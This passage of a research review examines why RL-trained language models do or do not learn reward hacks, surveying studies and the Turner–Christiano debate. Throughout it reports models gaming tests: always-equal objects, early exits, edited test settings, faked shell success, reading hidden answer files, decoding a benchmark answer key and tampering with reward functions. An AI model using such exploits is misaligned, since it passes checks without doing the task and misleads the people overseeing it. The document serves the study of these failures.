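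After a failed honest attempt, the model already has an expression and only needs to replace one number to change the target. Rewriting the check requires an idea that has little to do with arithmetic. This difference may be why the 3B model discovered how to change the target without help. Both files were editable in both runs, so even a model that hacks 60% of the time can leave another loophole in the same task unused.

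### Twenty-six loopholes at once

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had a harder time getting a model to hack. Its djinn project combined about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had a checker that only that exploit could fool, and a secure checker showed which solutions were correct. Some exploits were as simple as adding a particular string in a comment. In one of the harder ones, the program had to alter the inputs that the checker would later use to calculate the right answers. Each problem description contained a hint disguised as a specification, log or error message.

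The group trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single and repeated attempts, and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure checkers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because some faulty programs that weren't hacks passed tests with poor coverage.

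EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20b each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time, while Qwen did so less than 5% of the time. Qwen could evidently write many of these exploits but rarely did so unless asked. Under an ordinary training prompt, reinforcement learning would therefore have few exploits to reward.

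The project suspects that Qwen 3 doesn't carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. This would be a serious handicap in djinn, where 750 problems are spread evenly over 26 types of exploit and each exploit would work on only about 29 problems. If success with one type didn't make the others more likely, training would have to discover and reinforce each type almost separately.

The slow learning on djinn is unlikely to mean that Qwen 3 models resist hacking in general. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B hacked in every unmodified run on a simpler task, where a single trick worked on every problem and the prompt named the function to replace.

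The exploit rates that EleutherAI later measured don't help explain the slow learning, because they come from a GPT-OSS model that the group never trained with reinforcement learning. The group gives no comparable starting rate for the Qwen models it did train this way.

### Describing the hacks in advance

Anthropic made hacking more likely in another way, by telling the model about the hacks. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), it needed a model that had learned to hack, so it could study how that model behaved in other situations. It either described the hacks in the training prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents about them, such as invented articles and blog posts. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic reportedly found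 it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without such help.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The coding tasks had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to everything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change a settings file so that the test report showed "passed".

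| Where the model learned about the hacks | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20b and 120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training prompt, which also asked it not to use them | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| About 70,000 synthetic documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The documents taught the models about the hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three hacks in 25–30% of their answers, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But when the prompt didn't describe the hacks, the trained models used them extremely rarely before reinforcement learning, and the original models never used them in the same tests.

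GPT-OSS learned the hacks only when the prompt described them, even though the prompt also told it not to use them. The loopholes and their rewards were the same with and without the descriptions, so the descriptions most likely made the model try the hacks often enough for training to reinforce them. The comparison between GPT-OSS and Olmo is less controlled because the Olmo models started from an earlier stage of training, before their developers had taught them to act as assistants.

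Other settings also affected the result. For the runs that relied on documents, Golechha and colleagues had to use larger groups of rollouts and let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further in one update. On Olmo 32B, lower penalties for drifting from the starting model led to hacking more consistently. Switching to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, also made hacking more consistent, especially in the stronger models. A likely reason is that fewer honest solutions competed with the hacks.

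### A task that honest programs can't pass

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) uses a set-up that largely removes this competition. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program should fail. The model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected answers, and the prompt hinted at both hacks.

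Even so, some runs never learned to hack. Honest success can't explain this, because honest programs couldn't earn any reward. The runs lasted only 24 steps with a batch size of 4, so the model may have had too few chances to find a hack or too little time to reinforce one.

Jose and Stastny also trained a version of the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training tasks. Nearly every run that started from this version was hacking within 10 to 15 steps. The prompt already gave both versions hints, so the favourable view of hacking may have mattered as much as the extra knowledge. A model can know an exploit but rarely try it, which keeps the base rate low.

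### Hacks found without any introduction

GPT-OSS 120b can sometimes find hacks without the help of documents or prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov trained it and Kimi K2.5, another open model, on varied coding tasks without telling either model about the hacks. Both found their first hacks fairly easily. The hacks they found included exiting with a success code and returning an object that compares equal to everything. These were two of the three hacks that GPT-OSS 120b failed to learn from documents in the earlier experiment.

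The tasks probably account for much of this difference. Here the models could run commands and inspect files, and there were many ways to cheat. The researchers also ordered the tasks to encourage exploration, so a model that had learned an easy hack on one task could try something similar on the next. GPT-OSS even replaced the program that runs shell commands with one that always reports success, a trick the researchers hadn't foreseen.

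Kimi never found a hack on SWE-Fixer, one of the software repair tasks, even though skipping all its tests earned reward. Kimi started with a lower tendency to hack. The researchers also had trouble finding good training settings for it, which they mention as a possible cause, so the failure may have had little to do with the loophole itself.

### Which failures have a known cause?

To choose between these explanations, researchers need to count exploits while they are still rare. Most of the studies report only that the starting rate was low. Lyu and colleagues did count them in their experiments with language models as judges. At the starting rate they measured, their unmodified model should have written about eight junk answers during training. It wrote five, too few for any exploit to become common.

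The researchers also checked that their training could produce hacking. When they designed a judge to accept any answer without a box around it, the model was exploiting this by step 150, after about 300 accepted responses. When they fine-tuned the model on junk answers, all three runs with one of the vulnerable judges led to hacking, while none of the three matching runs without junk answers did. Both sets of runs used the same judge and problems, so neither a flaw in the training code nor competition from honest answers alone can explain why other runs failed to learn the exploit.

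Junk answers also took off more often when they made up more of the fine-tuning data. In the 24 main runs with four of the judges, none of the 112 combinations of run and junk answer took off when that answer made up 0.3% of the data. Two took off at 1.2%, and seven at 4.0%. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.056$), partly because one exploit tends to crowd out the others in a run.

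A starting rate "near zero" is much less informative. If one of the models in *Countdown-Code* had produced no hacks on 1,000 test puzzles before training, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a full run would contain at least 360 hacks. Qwen3-4B learned to hack in *Steering RL Training* from a starting rate of 0.09%, less than a third as high.

The six failures to learn the hack in *Countdown-Code* might also be due to training that was too short. Its learning rate was less than a twentieth of the one in *Steering RL Training*, and Deng and colleagues found that a much smaller reduction could delay hacking past the end of a run. The low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because several models hacked within 100 steps at the same rate once they had seen examples. But it reduces how much a model learns from each hack, which matters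 more when hacks are rare.

More training steps don't always make hacking more common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* extended runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, and hacking rates hardly changed. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on easy problems, junk answers were frequently rewarded but never spread. Together, these results are the best evidence that honest solutions can keep an exploit from taking over for a whole run.

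In other cases, a longer run could well have changed the conclusion. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge. They added a hidden bonus for one of four features: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset led to hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. If every run had stopped at step 400, at least one more would have shown no hacking.

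The model never learned to use blessing phrases on instruction-following tasks or the special format on health questions. It could produce both features, since it learned each on the other dataset and wrote them in 99% and 66% of attempts when asked directly. The researchers suspect that the features were too rare in those two settings and that the model needed many more training steps, but they didn't test this. Their judge checks every training output for the rewarded feature, so counting its detections would show whether the model was already earning the bonus occasionally.

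## Can an exploit become likely without ever having been sampled?

If a training log contains no exploits, training has never reinforced the exploit directly. The exploit may still have become more likely since training began. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives a formula for what direct reinforcement has to work with. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout contains some event, such as a redefined `run_tests()`, and let $a$ and $b$ be the success rates of rollouts with and without it. The event's share of successful rollouts exceeds its share of all rollouts by

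$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\Pr(R=1)}\,(a-b)$$

This is zero if $p$ is zero, and the paper concludes that reinforcement learning can't make an event likely if it never occurs in the rollouts. But a softmax policy usually gives an exploit a small positive probability, and that probability can change before the exploit is first sampled. Training may lower the probability of other outputs, or change weights that the exploit's probability also depends on. A model may also come across the exploit in the text it is reading.

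### Where the probability of a failed answer goes

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt: a faulty program with probability 0.90, an ordinary program with 0.0999 and the exploit with 0.0001. Training then lowers the faulty program's probability to 0.80. If the ratio between the other two stays the same, both double, because they now share 0.20 instead of 0.10. The ordinary program rises to 0.1998 and the exploit to 0.0002. The exploit's increase does not depend on the reward it would earn.

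The gain is also limited. Even if training eliminated the faulty program, the exploit's probability would rise only to 0.001, ten times its starting value. In general, removing an output with probability $p_1$ multiplies the probabilities of the others by $1/(1-p_1)$, which is large only if $p_1$ is close to 1.

Assuming a constant ratio overstates the exploit's gain. By Li's formula, penalizing one output raises each other output's logit in proportion to that output's probability, so the ordinary program's logit rises more than the exploit's. A single update large enough to bring the faulty program's probability down to 0.80 would raise the exploit's only to about 0.00013. Under GRPO, the faulty program loses probability only if another rollout in its group scores better, and that rollout gains much of the lost probability.

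A doubling can still matter for an exploit that is almost likely enough to be found. In the run of 2,048,000 rollouts considered earlier, an exploit with a probability of one in 10 million per rollout has an 18.5% chance of appearing at least once. Doubling that probability raises the chance to 34%.

The effect can be stronger at a single token, because models are often almost certain which token comes next. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the negative gradient, the part of the update that comes from failed rollouts. This part lowers the probability of the end marker at the point where a failed answer ended, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing, often with "Wait" and another check of its work.

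The experiments compared ordinary GRPO with a version that ignored failed rollouts, using Countdown puzzles and mathematics problems. With ordinary GRPO, which includes the negative gradient from failed rollouts, the models tried more distinct equations on Countdown during training, and their answers became longer. When failed rollouts were ignored, entropy collapsed, and answers to the mathematics problems more often ended in repeated tokens.

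A toy model shows the mechanism more clearly. At each step, the policy picks one of 100 actions or stops, and it earns a reward if it picks the right action before stopping. At first, it is very likely to stop. GRPO made stopping less likely, and the average rollout grew from 15 actions to 45. Once longer rollouts made the right action common enough to sample, training quickly reinforced it. Without negative gradients, neither rollout length nor reward increased.

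Setlur and colleagues also prove that if the most likely action is wrong, the probability that a negative update raises entropy is at least the probability of sampling that action. Without negative updates, entropy stays the same unless the model samples the right action.

In the coding example, the model ends its program 99% of the time and starts another function 1% of the time. If training lowered the chance of ending to 90% and raised the chance of another function to 10%, the exploit would become ten times as likely, or 1 in 1,000, even if the model had never redefined `run_tests()`. Training also makes ending more likely after programs that pass, so the model should learn to keep writing mainly after programs that resemble failures, which are also the ones where an exploit would make a difference.

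However, the probability freed by negative gradients goes mostly to tokens the model was already likely to write next. Negative gradients helped much less on multiplication, where the base model rarely checked its work. An exploit that begins with a very unlikely token would gain very little probability in absolute terms.

### How one output's update changes another

In a table of logits, an unsampled output can change only because probabilities must sum to 1. A network adds another connection, because it uses the same weights to compute the probability of every text. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the log-probability of an unsampled output $y$ on prompt $x$ changes by approximately

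$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \approx \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

This is the first-order approximation, which treats the function as a straight line over a short distance. The training step is the learning rate times the sampled gradient:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Substituting the second formula into the first gives

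$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \approx \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i A_i\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if the weight changes that make $y_i$ more likely also make $y$ more likely. A rewarded rollout then raises the probability of $y$, and a penalized one lowers it. If the inner product is negative, the effects reverse.

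For two different outputs in a table of whole-output logits, the inner product on the same prompt is

$$-\pi(y)-\pi(y_i)+\sum_{y'}\pi(y')^2$$

This expression contains only probabilities, so whether the two outputs resemble each other doesn't matter. If each prompt has its own table, the gradients of outputs on different prompts have an inner product of zero. In a neural network, two programs that use the same trick on different problems can have gradients that overlap strongly. Deng and colleagues' simulator included this kind of effect by letting a hack on one problem raise the probability of hacks on others.

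Parameter space therefore matters even when the obstacle is that an exploit hasn't been sampled. The angle between gradients matters here, rather than the height of the reward landscape. Two models could give every text the same probability, draw the same rollouts and receive the same rewards. If their weights produce those probabilities differently, the update could still make an unsampled exploit more likely in one model and less likely in the other.

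In the coding example, the exploit's base rate of 1 in 10,000 was the product of three probabilities: 1/100 for starting another function, 1/50 for naming it `run_tests` and 1/2 for leaving it empty. Suppose many of the honest programs that pass end with a short function that demonstrates the solution. If training on them raises the probability of starting another function to 1/2, the exploit's rate rises to 1 in 200, even if the exploit has never been sampled. If most passing programs end right after the solution, the exploit becomes rarer.

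Small changes can also add up. If each step raised an exploit's log-probability by 0.02, then 500 steps would raise it by 10, making the exploit about 22,000 times as likely. A probability of one in a billion would become roughly 1 in 45,000. The 0.02 is only an illustration, and the inner products change as the weights do. A developer who knows the exploit can track its probability without computing gradients, by measuring it under each saved version of the model.

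The sum contains the advantages of the sampled outputs but not the exploit's own reward. Because weights are shared, an update can still make an exploit more likely if it resembles something already rewarded, but the reward an unrelated output would earn has no effect on the update. It is hard to see, for example, how training on honest mathematics would make a lone "{" more likely just because a faulty judge accepts it.

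### Traits that spread alongside success

An exploit may become more likely because a trait that contributes to it becomes more common first. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning can amplify a trait that the reward doesn't target. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely it correlates with reproductive success, and replace reproductive success with reward. Their estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models trained with GRPO.

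Suppose programs pass more often when the agent reads the test file first, because the file shows the required output format. Training then makes reading the file common, even though the reward isn't for reading itself. An agent that has the file open is more likely to edit it than one that never looks, so reinforcing the reads that appear in rollouts can make an edit more likely even if no rollout has included one.

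This may be how easy problems made harder ones solvable in the graph experiments, where the model apparently learned to backtrack on small graphs. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) was an early demonstration with reward hacking. It trained models on a series of tasks that invited increasingly sophisticated cheating, and the trained models occasionally rewrote their own reward function, which none of the training tasks had taught them to do. EleutherAI's results with held-out exploits suggest the same thing, though they came from supervised training.

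A habit can also become more likely because it works in many environments. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments with different loopholes, with 1,000 rollouts in each. A trick that works in only one environment, and appears in one of its 1,000 rollouts, earns one reward. A habit of finding out what the grader checks earns 100 rewards if it is equally rare in each environment but works in all of them. The model could then apply that habit in a new environment whose loophole it has never sampled.

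*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a way to measure such pressures, called trait selection decomposition. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward for its own sake. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. In the model, the boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes.

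The evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models from different stages of one training run that their grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else. Models from later stages sided with the grader more often. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The replication was a course project on a single open model, so it does not show whether the effect depends on the model or on the variety of its training.

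### Learning what the grader accepts

If training teaches a model how its grader works, many exploits could become more likely at once. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang tracked this knowledge while training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on 3,200 programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. The model's programs could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to everything, by exiting early or by changing a settings file. The model saw only the problem statement, and its reward was the share of tests passed.

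At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same finished programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how a wrong program could pass. Two other language models scored the answers. The table shows when each ability crossed the researchers' threshold and when hacking became established.

| What they measured | Training step |
| --- | --- |
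| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the grader will accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong program can pass | 103 |
| Hacking in at least 25% of rollouts, at two checkpoints in a row | 164 |

A combined score for the three abilities also helped predict hacking. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of rollouts were hacks, those with high scores averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later. Checkpoints that were already hacking in 15–30% of rollouts but had low scores averaged only 25%.

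This order of events doesn't show that the model understood the exploit before sampling it. By the paper's definition, sustained hacking began at step 164, but one of its examples shows a hack at step 40. The model explained there that the always-equal object ensures equality with the target, so it apparently believed its program was correct. By step 140, it acknowledged that the program didn't solve the problem but expected the tests to accept it. The model therefore used at least this exploit before it clearly understood it, and it may have learned from rewarded hacks what the grader doesn't catch.

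Changing the grader produced better evidence that the knowledge is general. At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training with two of the three exploits blocked. Within 60 steps, the model used the remaining exploit in 49–61% of rollouts, depending on which one was left open. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before it started using the exploit more. But the model had already been hacking for a while, so the remaining exploit was probably not new to it.

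In another copy, they switched to a complete set of tests. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the combined score barely changed. When they brought back the faulty tests, the hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Knowledge of the hack that survived the switch could explain the faster return, but so could the 3% starting rate. At that rate, a group of 16 rollouts contains a hack about 39% of the time, so GRPO often had hacks to reinforce.

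Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge contributes to hacking. They found directions in the model's internal activity associated with the three abilities and removed them. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, while coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. This suggests that hacking relies partly on knowledge that training on other outputs can also change, as the inner-product formula would require.

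The researchers could test directly whether that is enough by discarding every rollout that used one chosen exploit, so the model never trained on it, and computing that exploit's probability at each checkpoint. If that probability rose while the model was learning from the other two exploits, shared weights would be the likely cause.

### Finding an exploit within an episode

An exploit can become likely without any change to the model's weights. The next token also depends on the text so far, which for an agent includes the results of its commands. An agent might almost never guess the path of a hidden answer file. But if it lists the file's folder in 10% of rollouts and opens the file in 20% of those, it reads the answers in 2% of rollouts.

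In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested already trained models in text-based games with a simulated file system. In some games, they planted the solution in a hidden file and counted any attempt to read it as a hack. In one experiment, each model played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, and kept its memory from one game to the next.

GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before their first hack. After that, they almost always hacked again. One likely reason is that the file's location was now in their context, so they no longer had to search for it. If a model has a 5% chance of finding the file in any one game, it has a 40% chance of finding it within ten games, and can then use the file in every remaining game. A training rollout that spans many games could therefore contain an exploit that shorter rollouts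 would rarely reach.

Trial and error only helps models that explore. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in the ten-game experiment. In a wider test of 12 models with three games in a row, three models never read a hidden solution, while Grok 4.1 Fast read one in 56.3% of attempts. Roth and colleagues also found that most models hacked more often when the games were harder, which suggests that failure can prompt a search for another way to win.

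### Copying from another agent

An agent that works alongside others may not need to search for an exploit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking a stated rule. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

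Among agents who could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated when the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Across ten comparisons with agents who worked alone or had an empty record, an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. If the same factor applied to an exploit with a probability of one in a million, that probability would rise to about 1 in 8,400. This is an extrapolation, since the cheats in these experiments weren't very rare to begin with.

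An example gives an agent both a method and a sign that the method is acceptable. To separate the two, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed how the record described it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated, so the method alone seems to explain part of the effect. Approval alone can matter too. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't told this.

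Exposure didn't work on every model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but an agent can also find one itself. If agents share their work, only one of them has to discover the exploit. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026, in which 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and fake solutions to the remaining problems then spread through a shared library in 27 minutes, while other agents audited them and filed complaints.

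An agent may lose what it picks up from its context when that context ends. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

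Reinforcement learning could make the effect last, although these experiments kept the weights fixed. If an agent copies a cheat during training and the grader accepts it, GRPO reinforces it like any other successful rollout. The exploit then becomes more likely when such a record is present, and the overlap between gradients determines how much of this increase carries over to prompts without one. Developers who train agents with shared files therefore need to measure an exploit's base rate with those files visible to the agent, because measuring it for an agent working alone could greatly underestimate it.

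## Does the need to sample an exploit first make reward hacking less dangerous?

If training reinforces only what a model samples, it may never reinforce some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. An agent could score extremely well by seizing control of its own reward signal, but training could not directly favour this behaviour until the agent had done it at least once. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, used this point against the common assumption that reinforcement learning will produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake.

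### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Convergence theorems guarantee that learning ends at the policy with the highest reward, which seems to predict such agents, but the theorems don't apply to the way real agents explore. Turner gives the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations leading to it, would eventually send the agent there to take the drug. But real agents don't try every action at least once, because doing so would soon kill them.

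Turner also argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, each press reinforces computations such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The robot may later work out that the button triggers reinforcement, but training has never rewarded it for acting on that knowledge. Turner accepts that a robot that pressed the button early in training, while exploring, would become more likely to press it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an exploit that the model has already sampled.

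In a note added in 2023, Turner also restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. Turner hadn't analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it does in most of the experiments described so far.

### Is exploration the relevant difficulty?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the need to sample an exploit first does not make reward hacking less dangerous. Unless the grader is perfect, the answer that earns the most reward will sometimes differ from the one that best completes the task, even on ordinary data. For example, an answer written to please a human rater will often score slightly higher than one written only to be correct. A model that understands its situation would earn more reward by choosing whatever it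 expects to score well, and gradient descent could favour that tendency without any unusual exploration.

The sampled gradient shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the rater, flattery adds 0.05 to the reward, and rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. Under GRPO, the average push toward flattery is about

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times \frac{0.05}{0.2} \approx 0.06$$

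By the earlier calculation, the average push toward an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability is about 0.000004 in groups of 16, even if every other rollout fails. The push toward flattery is about 16,000 times as strong, although flattery earns far less reward.

Christiano's objection therefore works for loopholes that ordinary answers already exploit to some degree. It is weaker for a remote exploit, such as overwriting a file that stores the reward, because ordinary answers contain no partial version of it for training to reinforce. It is still unclear whether learning to cater to the grader on ordinary answers would lead a model to the remote exploit.

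Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gave incomplete exploration more weight. An agent that has come to care about its task might avoid situations that would change what it cares about, much as people avoid addictive drugs. More generally, a model that can steer what it samples could also influence what it learns. But Byrnes preferred a weaker version of Turner's conclusion, that such agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

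Other replies mentioned methods that search for reward directly. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches ahead through possible moves for those most likely to win. The writer Gwern Branwen added that a model-free algorithm can train a network that does something similar internally.

Gwern gives the example of a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever, and if the rewards are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until further training changes its weights. A network that also receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and can then do so with its weights frozen. Both networks are trained with the same model-free algorithm, so we can't tell whether a trained network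 pursues reward just from knowing that the algorithm is model-free. Language-model agents resemble the second network because they can read the results of earlier attempts in their context.

### What observed reward hacking shows

After reward hacking had become common in language models, Turner argued that it didn't refute the essay. The term covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner considers nearly all the reward hacking observed so far to be specification gaming, which the essay was not about.

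Writing about getting a high reward doesn't prove that a model values reward for its own sake either. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating the way AI systems talk in its training data, or seeking reward as a means to another goal.

Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as evidence that models rarely go further. By Turner's count, the model in that paper changed its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is rare for a finished model, but it would be a high starting rate for further training. If the same opportunity came up in every rollout, a run of 2,048,000 rollouts would contain about 500 such changes, and a grader that rewarded them could make them much more common.

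Turner has also withdrawn part of the original case. Turner had assumed in the essay that a system would develop other motivations before it learned about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner considers reward optimization more likely now than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

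Training reinforces a successful hack whatever the model's motive, so the motive doesn't matter much for the exploits considered so far. It could matter later, because a model that cares about the reward itself may look for loopholes where a model that has memorized one trick would not.

### Exploits that a model can plan

The four-step exploit in the discussion of sparse reward had a probability of one in 100 million because the agent took each step only 1% of the time. A more capable agent might reason that the expected answers must be stored somewhere and decide to get them. If it forms this plan in 1% of rollouts and then takes each of the other three steps 90% of the time, the probability is

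$$0.01 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.0073$$

or about 1 in 137. The run that had a 2% chance of containing the exploit would now contain about 15,000 of them. The grader and the number of rollouts are the same, so an exploit that a weak model would almost never sample can be common in a strong one.

Some models that had read about hacks still rarely tried them, so knowledge alone isn't enough. But models do sometimes plan exploits of this kind. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that in some runs of a web-research test called BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. A model that chose each step independently of the others would be very unlikely to complete such a sequence.

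Training can also make this kind of reasoning more common. Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed their model the same set of programs that passed the faulty tests without solving the task. At step 40, the model's reasoning justified 82% of them as correct. By step 200, it justified only 14% and identified 74% as wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the study of o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that reasoning about the grader or the test itself also increased during reinforcement learning.

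### Do stronger models hack more?

Rogero finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on held-out tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones had a smaller gap between the two scores, though none closed it. This measure can't fully separate exploitation from poor programming, because a weak model may write brittle code that just happens to pass the visible tests.

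*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counted specific exploits, such as reading the grader's files or inventing the results of a skipped step. Exploit rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but was trained with less emphasis on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a model's training can matter more than its general ability.

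Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the same exploits available. The median successful honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models. This overall pattern is more convincing than any one model's increase, and the smaller rates call for caution. Thaman describes 60 scored steps per model in each family of tasks, plus 35 longer chains in total, so a single exploit should make up at least 1% of a family's results. However, the paper lists several rates between 0.3% and 0.8%.

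A stronger model is better at finding loopholes, but it also solves more tasks honestly, so an exploit has less of an advantage. Developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, though, so a stronger model may be better at finding loopholes without solving a larger share of its tasks honestly.

### Loopholes faster than reviewers

Developers can also add loopholes faster than they remove them. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that by spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them." In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

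The statement attributes the backlog mainly to the number of new environments, so it isn't direct evidence that stronger models find more loopholes. But Anthropic writes in a later assessment of security incidents that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its reward function. This makes Turner's argument less reassuring, because exploiting ordinary loopholes may have led the model toward remote ones. The result doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect, since Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws. The statement also gives no rate for the tampering, and another language model simulated the results of the model's actions.

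### After a run with no observed hacking

Suppose a developer sees no hacking during a training run. If the model really never sampled an exploit, the run can't have directly taught it to use the loophole.

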